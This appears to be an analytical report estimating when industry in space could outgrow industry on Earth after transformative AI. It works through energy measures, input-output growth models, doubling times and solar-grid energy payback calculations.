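# Could space industry outweigh industry on Earth soon after transformative AI?

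## The question and the quantities to compare

Industry in space today consists of satellites, a couple of crewed stations and some probes, almost all of them built on the ground and launched whole. Human activity on Earth uses about 20 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) of power. The idea that space might soon overtake Earth comes from research on advanced AI. If AI and robots could do all the work of production, including making more robots, industry might repeatedly double in a year or less. That growth would run up against Earth's limits within years, but the limits in space are much higher.

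How much further industry could grow in space depends on the Sun's output, which is about 2.2 billion times the energy that reaches Earth. An industry in space that captured one millionth of that output would have about 2,200 times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about 19 million times the energy humanity now uses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, therefore suggests that with continued growth, industry in space could dwarf industry on Earth, and that whoever got there first might turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance.

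The hard part of the question is when space industry could outweigh industry on Earth. Space has far more room for industry to grow, but industry there would start from almost nothing. Earth starts with all the mines, factories, power stations and skilled workers, and every machine that might begin an industry elsewhere has to leave the ground on a rocket.

### The order of events

In this report, transformative AI means AI that can do nearly all the work humans do, including physical work through robots. This is stricter than the common usage, which covers any AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

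Researchers usually expect cognitive work to speed up first. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research, which produces better systems that do the next round faster. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them, and so how quickly new technology arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has AI research effort growing fivefold each year once it matches the human total in a conservative scenario, and 25-fold in an aggressive one. The human research workforce grows about 4% a year. On the paper's simple model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take a roughly 600-fold rise in total research effort over that decade. The conservative scenario gives a ten-million-fold rise. Slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment would reduce the gains, but even after the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold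 to allow for them, the conservative scenario exceeds it by a factor of about 1,000.

An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart of the feedback loop in software. Automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so growth feeds itself. No single robot needs to copy itself, as long as the whole system of mines, mills, chip plants and assembly lines can reproduce itself without human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives several reasons to expect this loop to start later than the one in software. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, takes place entirely on computers, and produces documents from which an AI can learn, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather.

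The industrial loop is also slower. A company can run millions of copies of a newly trained AI at once, but even with a perfect robot design it would need years to build millions of robots. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while Forethought guesses that the doubling time for robot technology is one to four years.

This order matters for space because AI could do much of the design work for rockets, mining machines and orbital factories before the number of factories on Earth has multiplied much. But Forethought concedes that some research needs physical infrastructure and might speed up only once the industrial explosion is under way. Developing a machine that extracts metal from lunar soil seems to be an example, since someone has to test it in vacuum and dust. The economists Trammell and Korinek give another reason to distinguish the two explosions. In their analysis,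 automating production so that machines can self-replicate raises the growth rate dramatically, while automating research speeds up that change but may not cause it alone.

The speed of industrial growth is easiest to state as a doubling time, the time industry takes to double its capacity. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year for fully automated production, though the end of its appendix gives "a few years". *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also estimates about a year, using standard data on US industry.

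*AI industrial takeoff*, a series in which Binder sets out his calculations, reports that most economists expect a few percentage points of growth at best. A comment accompanying a forum repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, said that his analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. Such figures give the speed of growth if machines can do all the work and if owners and governments let them, and it is uncertain whether either condition will hold.

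### Choosing a measure

Comparing industry in space with industry on Earth requires a common unit. Money, the usual unit, works badly here because prices are meaningful only where people trade, and a factory on the Moon that makes parts for other lunar factories may never sell anything. Robots might also make manufactured goods so cheap that a thousandfold rise in output would raise its total value only modestly. Counting the goods themselves avoids prices only when the goods are of one kind, because adding lorries to microchips requires weighting them by something like price.

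Mass processed is physical and easy to define, but it overstates industry on Earth relative to industry in space. Much of the tonnage that industry moves on Earth is sand, gravel and cement for structures that must withstand weight and weather, while a solar collector in free fall can be a thin sheet. Computing may be the closest measure of what would be valuable in an economy full of AI. But it leaves out mining and manufacturing, and the amount of computation per watt changes with every generation of chips.

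Energy captured is the least bad quantity to compare. Every industrial process needs energy, statisticians already count it, and physicists know the total supply from the Sun to within about a percent. Energy also converts roughly into other things people care about. For example, Forethought divides 5% of the sunlight that hits Earth by the 100 watts a human body uses to get 100 trillion humanoid robots, assuming the robots are as efficient as human bodies.

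Still, comparisons in watts are misleading if they mix different kinds of power. Good commercial solar panels turn a little over a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so a petawatt (PW, a thousand terawatts) of electricity takes between 4 and 5 PW of sunlight. Comparing sunlight intercepted in space with electricity delivered on the ground therefore makes space look more than four times too large.

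Counting fuel by its energy content causes an error in the other direction. Evans and Nam (2026) explain on the climate news site Carbon Brief that world totals in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) count coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel by the energy that goes into the system, but wind and solar by the electricity that comes out. About two-thirds of this primary energy is lost, mostly as waste heat, before it moves a car or warms a room. The 20 TW of world energy use therefore delivers only about 7 TW of useful energy, and a terawatt of electricity in orbit could do the work of up to three terawatts of fuel on the ground. Until 2024 the review's editors adjusted for this by counting wind and solar as the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. They dropped the adjustment in 2025, so totals from older editions are not comparable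 with newer ones. The error from counting fuel this way should shrink as industry on Earth switches to electricity.

Rated capacity is also a misleading basis for comparing solar power in space and on Earth. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) records 542 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) of new solar panels in 2024 and 605 GW in 2025. Yet solar output in 2025 rose by only 600 terawatt-hours, an average of about 68 GW through the year. Night, cloud and low sun reduce a typical new panel's average output to around 12% of its rating. The same panel in an orbit with constant sunlight would run near its full rating all year, so comparing rated capacities would understate output in space roughly eightfold.

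For these reasons, all the estimates below count watts of supply averaged over the year, which means fuel or electricity on the ground and electricity in space. This measure remains imperfect, because a fleet of satellites that only runs computers might capture more energy than all of Earth's industry uses and still be unable to make its own spare parts.

### Reference values

The IEA puts world energy supply in 2025 at 655 exajoules (an exajoule, EJ, is a billion billion joules), an average of 20.8 TW. The Energy Institute's total is just over 600 EJ, or about 19 TW. A round figure between the two is 20 TW. Both bodies count about 520 EJ of fossil fuels, so the gap comes almost entirely from how much nuclear and renewable energy they count. The electricity total is much smaller, at 32,132 terawatt-hours in 2025 by the IEA's count, or an average of 3.7 TW.

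The solar figures follow from the intensity of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with a radius of 6,371 km, an area of about 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it receives 174 PW at the top of the atmosphere, which Forethought rounds up to 200 PW. Multiplying the same intensity by the area of a sphere around the Sun with a radius of 150 million km gives the Sun's total output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth therefore receives one part in 2.2 billion of that output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the share as "two-billionths", which is over four times too high and probably a slip for one two-billionth.

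| Quantity | Value | Doublings from 20 TW |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use, 2025 | 20 TW | 0 |
| One petawatt | 1,000 TW | 5.6 |
| Sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere | 174 PW | 13.1 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 44.1 |

Humanity thus uses a little over 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

### Counting doublings

The last column of the table gives the number of doublings from a level A to a level B, which is log₂(B/A). For example, going from 20 TW to 1 PW is a fiftyfold rise, which takes log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings. Five doublings would reach 640 TW, and six would reach 1,280 TW.

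Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the number of years. If industry on Earth doubled every year, it would grow from 20 TW to 1 PW in 5.6 years. If it doubled every three years, that would take 17 years. World energy demand grew 1.3% in 2025, according to the IEA. At that rate, it would double every 54 years, and growing from 20 TW to 1 PW would take about three centuries.

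If doubling times shrink as technology improves, the total time is the sum of the individual doubling times, rather than one doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Six doublings of one year each take six years, but if the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about 4.7 years.

Errors in the starting level matter much less than errors in the doubling time. Using the IEA's total instead of the Energy Institute's changes the starting level by about an eighth of a doubling, or about seven weeks of growth if industry doubles yearly. Starting from electricity alone, at 3.7 TW, raises the number of doublings needed to reach 1 PW only from 5.6 to 8.1. But getting the doubling time wrong by a factor of two doubles or halves the estimated time to reach 1 PW.

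Suppose the first self-expanding industry in space starts with 1 GW of power, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. It would need 19.9 doublings to reach 1 PW, more than three times as many as industry on Earth would need.

### What the estimate needs

The crossover is the date at which industrial capacity in space equals capacity on Earth. Estimating it takes five inputs:

1. The ground growth rate, meaning the doubling time of automated industry on Earth, first with today's production methods and then with better ones. One constraint on it is the energy payback time, the time an energy system needs to produce the energy it took to build.
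2. The ground ceiling, the level of energy use at which growth on Earth stops, for physical reasons such as waste heat or for political ones.
3. Launched capacity, or how many watts of equipment rockets can carry up from Earth each year. The stated targets of SpaceX, the largest launch company, are an obvious place to begin.
4. The space growth rate, the doubling time of an industry that feeds on material from the Moon or asteroids. It depends heavily on closure, the share of its own parts that the industry can make without imports from Earth.
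5. The development delay, the time between transformative AI and a working seed, which is the equipment that must be in place in space before industry there can grow from local materials.

If industry on Earth could grow without limit and doubled as fast as industry in space, space industry, which starts smaller, would never catch up through its own growth, because the ratio between the two would stay the same. For space to catch up, growth on Earth has to slow or stop, industry in space has to grow faster, or rockets have to keep delivering enough equipment to close the gap.

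## Estimating growth on the ground with today's production methods

The first input is the doubling time of industry on Earth. Economists usually model growth by adding all workers, from barristers to bricklayers, into one quantity and all physical capital, from bulldozers to bridges, into another. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks such models are poorly suited to a world without human workers. He instead uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to calculate how quickly the machines that produce those goods could make more of themselves.

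### What the tables record

Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest complete set covers 402 industries in 2017. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

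The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is decent evidence that an industry's mix of inputs stays stable over a few years of ordinary growth. No economy has doubled every year, so nobody has been able to test the tables at that growth rate.

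Binder sets out the calculation in the first part of a series that he also posted on forums as *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using 398 of the industries. An industry's output can go to five places. Other industries use it up, it replaces worn-out equipment, it adds new equipment, households consume it, or foreigners buy it. To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero. For every industry, then:

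output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

If all industries grow at the same rate g, the new equipment they need each year is g times the equipment already in place. Output must cover this new equipment as well as the inputs used up and the yearly wear, which in matrix notation is x = Ax + Dx + gBx. Here x is the list of outputs and, per dollar of output, A holds the inputs used up, D the yearly wear and B the stock of equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g that such an economy can sustain. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* presents his model of an economy as a set of activities, each with the goods it uses and the goods it makes. For Binder's version, a standard theorem about matrices guarantees one highest rate and one mix of industries that can sustain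 it.

### An example with two industries

Suppose an economy has only two industries. One makes machines, meaning everything durable, including factories, robots, chips and power stations. The other makes materials, including energy, which production uses up. The round figures below give a result close to Binder's.

- Making $1 of machines a year uses up $0.40 of materials and takes a plant worth $0.50.
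- Making $1 of materials a year uses up $0.20 of materials and takes a plant worth $1.50.
- Every plant loses a tenth of its value each year to wear.

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year. This uses $40 of materials, so the materials industry has to make $50, because it consumes a fifth of its own output. The machine plants are then worth $50 and the materials plants $75, for a total stock of $125. Replacing worn-out machines uses $12.50 of the new ones, which leaves $87.50 to add to the stock. The economy therefore grows at 87.5/125, or 70% a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in ln(2)/0.7, or 0.99 years.

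If people kept half of the surplus for themselves, growth would fall to 35% a year and the economy would take two years to double.

Construction delays also slow growth. Suppose every new machine waits half a year before it starts work. The machines starting work today were then made half a year ago, when the economy was smaller, so the annual growth rate g must satisfy g = 0.8e^(−0.5g) − 0.1, where 0.8 is the $100 of machines made per $125 of stock and 0.1 is wear. The solution is 52% a year, a doubling time of 1.3 years. A two-year wait raises the doubling time to 2.2 years. The effect of a longer delay is limited because, when growth is slower, the economy expands less during each year of waiting.

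### Replacing workers with robots and chips

The 2017 tables describe industries that employ human workers. Binder removes the workers and adds two industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every existing industry then buys from these two in proportion to the wages it used to pay.

He prices a robot body at $30,000, because its parts resemble those of a car. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He bases the chip cost on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a thousand trillion operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that figure, one data-centre server costing $425,000, including its share of building and cooling, would replace over a hundred workers. However, Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

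In Binder's series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run today's hours, although his article says such an increase would not significantly affect the growth rate. Binder puts the current price of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so for robot bodies this pessimistic case is close to today's price. Mass production should lower that price, but the first factories would have to buy their robots before it did.

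### The steady rate

The table gives doubling times in years, converted from the growth rates in Binder's series. Each row includes one more cost than the row above it.

| | Plants run today's hours | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and chips at their central cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
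| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. His headline figure of about a year comes from this range and holds with delays included. He gets similar rates from the tables of other rich countries. The last row uses a textbook model of how people trade consumption now against growth later, and he offers it only as an illustration. In a simpler version in his article, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

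The table probably understates how much energy would slow growth. An economy that grew severalfold would use up the cheap oil, and burning coal instead would be ruinous for the climate, so it would have to run mostly on electricity from other sources. The doubled equipment cost in the third row is meant to cover this switch as well as poorer ores, but when Binder models the switch directly, the cost is much higher. Even at the costs forecasters project for 2030, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.5 with solar panels and batteries, or 1.4 with nuclear power, assuming plants run day and night and there are no delays. Adding his construction delays to the solar case would bring it to roughly 1.7 years. At today's costs, he estimates that an electrified economy's doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

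The solar case also includes only four hours of battery storage, too little to power a grid through the night. Two years therefore looks like a safer figure than one year for an economy using today's methods without fossil fuels, unless solar power becomes much quicker to build, as Binder argues in a later part of the series.

### The slow start

An economy can only grow this fast if it already consists mostly of industries that make machines, metal and buildings. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from 1.1% of US output today to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how long the change would take.

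In the two-industry example, if most of the $125 of plants served consumers, the economy would make only $20 of machines a year instead of $100. Wear would still take $12.50, leaving $7.50, so the stock would grow at 6% a year instead of 70%. Growth would pick up if the owners put every spare machine into a balanced set of new machine and materials plants, because each $1.25 of new plant adds $1 a year to machine output. After t years the stock would be 114.3 + 10.7e^(0.7t) dollars. It would take 3.6 years to double for the first time, 1.5 years for the second and 1.2 for the third.

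Binder's model covers 71 industries and holds consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Utilities, mostly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment per unit of output. If plants run today's hours, utility output doubles in 4.3 years, doubles again in another 1.9, and doubles a third time in another 1.5. Running every plant day and night shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but an average construction delay of half a year lengthens it again to about four years.

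This matters for a comparison in watts, because energy supply lags behind the machine-making industries in the early years. A world that had barely doubled its energy supply could have many times more robots and machine tools than today. Binder projects that the number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run day and night.

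At the start, raising the savings rate above about 70% does little to speed growth, because the limit is then how quickly the machine-making industries can expand. Reusing existing buildings and equipment does not help much either. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of them, but most are in use or are housing, which is poorly suited to use as factories. Binder finds that reusing them would save a few months at most. A low savings rate has a larger effect. If people reinvest only 30% of output and construction takes a year on average, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

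A reasonable middle case assumes that half of output is reinvested, plants run day and night, and delays average half a year. Electricity then doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. If the whole world's energy use grew at the same pace, it would reach 40 TW after 4.3 years and 80 TW after 6.6. Reaching 1 PW takes another 3.6 doublings. If owners then reinvest nearly everything and each doubling takes 1.2 years, industry reaches 1 PW about 11 years after full automation. If each doubling takes 2.3 years, it takes 15 years. If energy use doubled every year from the first day, it would reach 1 PW in only 5.6 years. Treating the whole world as if it had American industry is also optimistic, since many countries have few factories to start from.

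The model assumes a planner who knows the best route and robots that can do everything from the first day. Real investors would probably take longer to redirect their money. On the other hand, an economy close to full automation would already have built many robot factories and data centres. Binder mentions both points but doesn't estimate their net effect, and it's hard to see how anyone could yet.

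### Known methods that firms have abandoned

All the figures so far come from replacing each worker with a robot and changing nothing else. Firms chose their current production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets them choose again from methods used today or in the past.

Factories without people need no offices, payroll departments or drivers' cabs. Dropping these brings the growth rate to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles yearly, because the economy will have grown a billionfold before the machine wears out.

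The larger gain comes from old production methods. US industry in 1947 used more workers and less machinery for each tonne of steel than it does now. When robots make labour cheap, a mill with fifty workers and little machinery is a better deal than one with five workers and a lot of machinery. Binder found 97 industries whose products he could compare across tables from 1947 to 2017, and had a program pick the cheapest method for each. Using only goods that he could compare in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, and leaving out offices, he gets a growth rate of 1.12 a year, which means doubling in seven months. Using all 97, and also assuming better management and cheaper equipment, gives 1.69 to 1.84 a year, which means doubling in under five months. His overall estimate for the doubling time is four to eight months.

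The slower end of that range is much better supported than the faster end. The AI model Claude estimated Binder's limits on how far firms could cut the cost of each type of equipment, and no measurements support them. His delays leave out permits and queues. For example, he counts a power transformer as three months' work, though buyers now wait years for one. Queues might well disappear in a balanced economy, but they would be worst in the first few years, when everyone wanted transformers at once.

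Delays also limit how much growth better production methods can add. In the two-industry example, doubling what each plant can make would lift growth from 70% to 150% a year if new machines started work at once. With a half-year delay, it would lift growth only from 52% to 91%.

### AI-directed workers and the first robots

In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, AI directs human workers, so growth need not wait for robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could correct their mistakes, redesign the process and coordinate thousands of people on one project. Forethought estimates that this could double the output of individual workers and triple that of organisations through better management. Output would double again as office workers moved into manual jobs once AI did their old ones. Together, these gains would multiply output by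 twelve, which Forethought rounds to about tenfold. In the forum version of the note, Forethought suggests that this could happen within a few years.

Tenfold seems too high. The threefold gain from better management is based on the assumption that AI could close the gap between average and top firms. Binder uses US data on the same kind of gap and estimates a much smaller gain. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he attributes only a third of the spread to things AI could fix, such as management and research.

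Making ten times as many cars would also take roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, even if AI directed the workers, and steelworks and power stations can't raise their output tenfold by working harder. Running every US plant every hour of the week would raise Binder's growth rate by a factor of 2.3. A two- or threefold gain from AI-directed labour is more plausible, but even that would raise energy use only as fast as power supply could expand.

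For the next stage, in which robots build robots, Forethought estimates how long the number of robots would initially take to double. One method starts from US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake). If all of that value went into new factories, the stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

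The other method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and as well as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots would soon fill the existing factories, and building new ones in weeks would cost far more than building them over a year or two, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about one year to account for cheap AI labour in design and management. Forethought reasonably gives this method less weight, since the adjustments are larger than the initial estimate.

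The agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the first method uses the same government accounts as his tables, and Forethought credits him and a colleague with suggesting it.

The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently, mostly because demand was weak. Today's industrial robots follow fixed programs and are worth buying only for repetitive jobs, so manufacturers had little reason to build more. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, so a doubling time of one to two years for robots would be fast but not unheard of. At first, though, it would tell us little about growth in the whole economy, because there are still so few robots.

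### Objections to fast growth

**Some tasks may be hard to automate.** Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do them. If humans still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. This assumes people can change jobs easily, but retraining a lawyer to service turbines takes time. Twenty-fold growth would also raise energy use only from 20 to 400 TW, still short of a petawatt. If humans had to do one task in five, production would run out of workers at 100 TW.

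The economists Jones and Tonetti have historical evidence that the remaining tasks matter. They calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in US private-sector productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. In their model, tasks depend on each other, so the weakest links limit total output. This evidence is about productivity, whereas Binder's economy grows by building more machines of the same kind, and his rate assumes that no weak links remain. But their result is a good reason to doubt that automating 90% of the work would bring 90% of the growth.

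**Adoption could be slow.** Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That's fair when asking whether an industrial explosion will happen, but delay matters more when comparing growth on Earth and in space from the date such AI arrives, because a five-year delay on the ground could mean several fewer doublings. If firms and governments were slow to adopt robots on Earth while engineers went ahead with equipment for space, space industry would overtake Earth's sooner.

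**Governments might forbid it.** Binder expects competition to defeat most bans. A US state that banned the robots would lose the factories to its neighbours, and a country that banned them would soon face rivals with far larger industries. The same pressure applies to savings. If two equally large countries could both grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would be about twice as large after two years. The argument is strong when one country imposes a ban, but weaker when the few countries that make advanced chips and machine tools do so together, because a small country that welcomed the robots would still have to import these or learn to make them.

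Rules that slow growth without stopping it seem more likely than bans. In Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder, output still doubles roughly yearly under heavy regulation. His table of delays gives a rough check. If permits and building work delayed every structure by two years and equipment by six months, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and output would double about every year and a half.

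**People might not want that much.** Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new products. Ten times today's energy use is 200 TW, so consumer demand could support a lot of growth, but perhaps not enough to reach a petawatt. Further growth would have to come from owners who wanted more machines for their own sake, or from states that feared falling behind. In the fastest-growing economy in Binder's model, nobody buys anything for personal use, so it describes an arms race much better than a market.

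**Most economists forecast far less growth.** In a well-known 2024 estimate, Daron Acemoglu put AI's gain to US output at about 1% over a decade. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumed AI would get no better than it was in 2023. Binder treats the low forecasts as predictions that full automation won't happen, and concedes that they may be right. Most of the disagreement seems to be about whether it will happen, since economists who assume it, such as Trammell and Korinek, also find fast growth.

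Current data cannot settle how fast industry on Earth could grow after transformative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated monthly, follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and reports no decisive evidence of a takeoff. Both those who expect explosive growth and those who doubt it would predict this, because AI cannot yet do most physical work.

**The method shows what is possible rather than what is likely.** The comment on Moorhouse's interview made this complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) similarly described two earlier reports as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Binder's results support the complaint. With free labour, the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017, yet actual growth after the war was a few percent a year, because labour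 wasn't free. The maximum rate has never predicted actual growth, and Binder gives no probability that it would start to.

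## Estimating growth on the ground with better technology

Binder's one-year doubling time assumes no new technology. If today's solar panels supplied the power, two years would be a safer estimate. Better technology would help most with energy.

### Why energy sets the pace

Every mine, factory and robot needs energy, and so does building the power supply. Suppose making a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) and the panel then produces 10 MJ a day. Its energy payback time, the time it needs to produce the energy it took to build, is ten days.

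If the owners spend all the output on more panels, they add a tenth to their stock each day. New panels start contributing at once, so the stock doubles in ln(2)/0.1, or 6.9 days. In general:

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

No economy can keep doubling its energy supply faster than this, even if labour, land and machines are free. An economy can grow faster by using energy more efficiently, but not for many doublings.

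In the fourth part of his series, published in 2026, Binder calculates the payback time of every industry in the US tables. This is the time an industry's plants would take to make enough output to replace themselves. With today's fuels, oil and gas extraction is the slowest at 41 days, followed by electricity at 30, machine tools at 29 and steel at 18. If the economy runs on electricity from today's solar farms, the payback time for electricity rises to 1.6 years, while the others fall or barely change. Electricity's payback time alone limits the economy to doubling at most every 1.1 years, and Binder's full model gives a doubling time of 1.4 years.

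Among the alternatives to fossil fuels, Binder concentrates on solar power. Nuclear reactors could in principle take only days or weeks to generate the energy used to build them, but they are large and slow to construct. Wind and hydropower are too limited in scale.

### A solar grid that lasts one year

Engineers could shorten the payback time by using less energy to make each kilogram of material, or by using fewer kilograms. For the most common metals, the energy per kilogram can't fall much further. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum.

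The second has much more potential. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and most of their mass is there to help them survive decades outdoors. Such durability adds little value in an economy that doubles every few months, so Binder designs every part of his system to last one year.

His panel is a plastic film, much like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the staples. The film encloses two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Plastic accounts for about half of the energy needed to make the panel.

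A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. A solar panel that converts 25% of that to electricity and loses a fifth to dust, heat and wiring produces 40 watts per square metre. Making a square metre of panel takes 4.08 MJ, which the panel generates in 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

The rest of the grid takes much longer to repay. Binder's main example delivers steady power to users 1,000 km away. Each watt that it delivers amounts to 0.0864 MJ a day, which gives these payback times:

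| Part of the grid | Energy to build, MJ per watt delivered | Payback, days |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The panels take longer than 28 hours here because the grid needs extra ones to make up for storage and transmission losses. At this rate, building 20 TW of the system would take about as much energy as the world now uses in ten days.

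For storage, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let the iron rust in air as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries. But iron ore costs almost nothing to obtain, and lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material per unit of energy stored.

Storage also reduces the amount of conductor that long power lines need. Without it, a line carries no power at night and a peak at noon, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as a line carrying the same average power steadily. At 500 km, the grid without storage still has a slightly shorter payback time, 6.7 days compared with 7.2 with storage. At 1,000 km, its payback time is 12.3 days, compared with 10.4 with storage.

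The distance between the solar panels and the users affects the payback time more than anything else in the design. With storage, the payback time is 4.3 days if they are side by side and 28 days if they are 3,000 km apart. An economy trying to grow quickly would therefore put its factories in sunny deserts, near the panels. Even if every process ran at the thermodynamic minimum, the 1,000 km system would still have a payback time of 3.4 days.

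### Counting the factories

The ten-day figure includes the energy that goes into the grid, but not the energy that goes into the smelters, fabrication plants and vehicles that build it. In a slowly growing economy, a smelter runs for decades, so the energy used to build it is tiny per tonne of metal. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, most smelters are new and have made little metal so far, so the energy used to build them is much larger per tonne.

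Binder measures this with a breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before its output embodies as much energy as the plant took to build. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules to build (a terajoule is a million MJ). It makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes 62 terajoules to produce, so it breaks even in about 16 days.

If the economy grows at a rate g per day, the average age of its plants is 1/g days. At 10% a day, the average age is ten days, so a smelting cell with a breakeven time of 16 days adds 16/10, or 1.6, times the energy that goes directly into the aluminium. In general, a process that contributes T days to the payback time contributes T × (1 + g × breakeven time) days once its plant is included. Aluminium smelting contributes about 3 days directly, and its plant adds about 46g days.

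Adding up all 36 processes, the direct payback time T is 10.4 days, and the capital term B, which is the sum of each process's direct days times its breakeven days, is 154 days squared. The full payback time is then T + gB. The fastest possible growth rate is one divided by the payback time, so:

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1, or 154g² + 10.4g − 1 = 0

The quadratic formula gives g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154). The square root is 26.9, so g is 16.5/308, or 0.0536 a day. The doubling time is 0.693/0.0536, or 12.9 days. If the factories took nothing to build, it would be 7.2 days. The factories add about eight days to the payback time, nearly as much as the grid.

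Delays lengthen the doubling time further. Energy spent before the grid produces power could have built more panels in the meantime, so each joule is weighted by e^(g × days of waiting). With robots working around the clock in neighbouring factories, the wait for the grid's materials averages only 2.4 days. Much of that wait is overnight, since a field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. The wait for factories is longer, usually two to three weeks, and up to five for those that have to warm up slowly, such as aluminium cells. Together, these delays raise the doubling time to about 16 days.

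| Design | Payback of the grid alone, days | Doubling time with factories, days | Doubling time with factories and delays, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users on site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Users on site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Users 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| Users 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

A very short payback time is less useful than it looks. In the first row, the grid's payback time is under two days, but the factories that build it still take a week to double.

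These figures don't include time lost moving goods between factories. Binder finds that even with up to 12 days of transport or waiting at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would still be between ten days and a month, depending on the design.

### What is unproven

Binder's design assumes decades of engineering advances, and several of its parts do not yet exist as products. No one makes tandem perovskite cells, the two-layer kind he proposes, at commercial scale. The best laboratory cells convert 28% of sunlight. His calculation uses 25%, the top of the 22–25% range he expects from a finished panel. A panel also has to survive a year of rain and ultraviolet light behind plastic sheets 12 to 15 micrometres thick, with only thin aluminium oxide barriers to keep out moisture.

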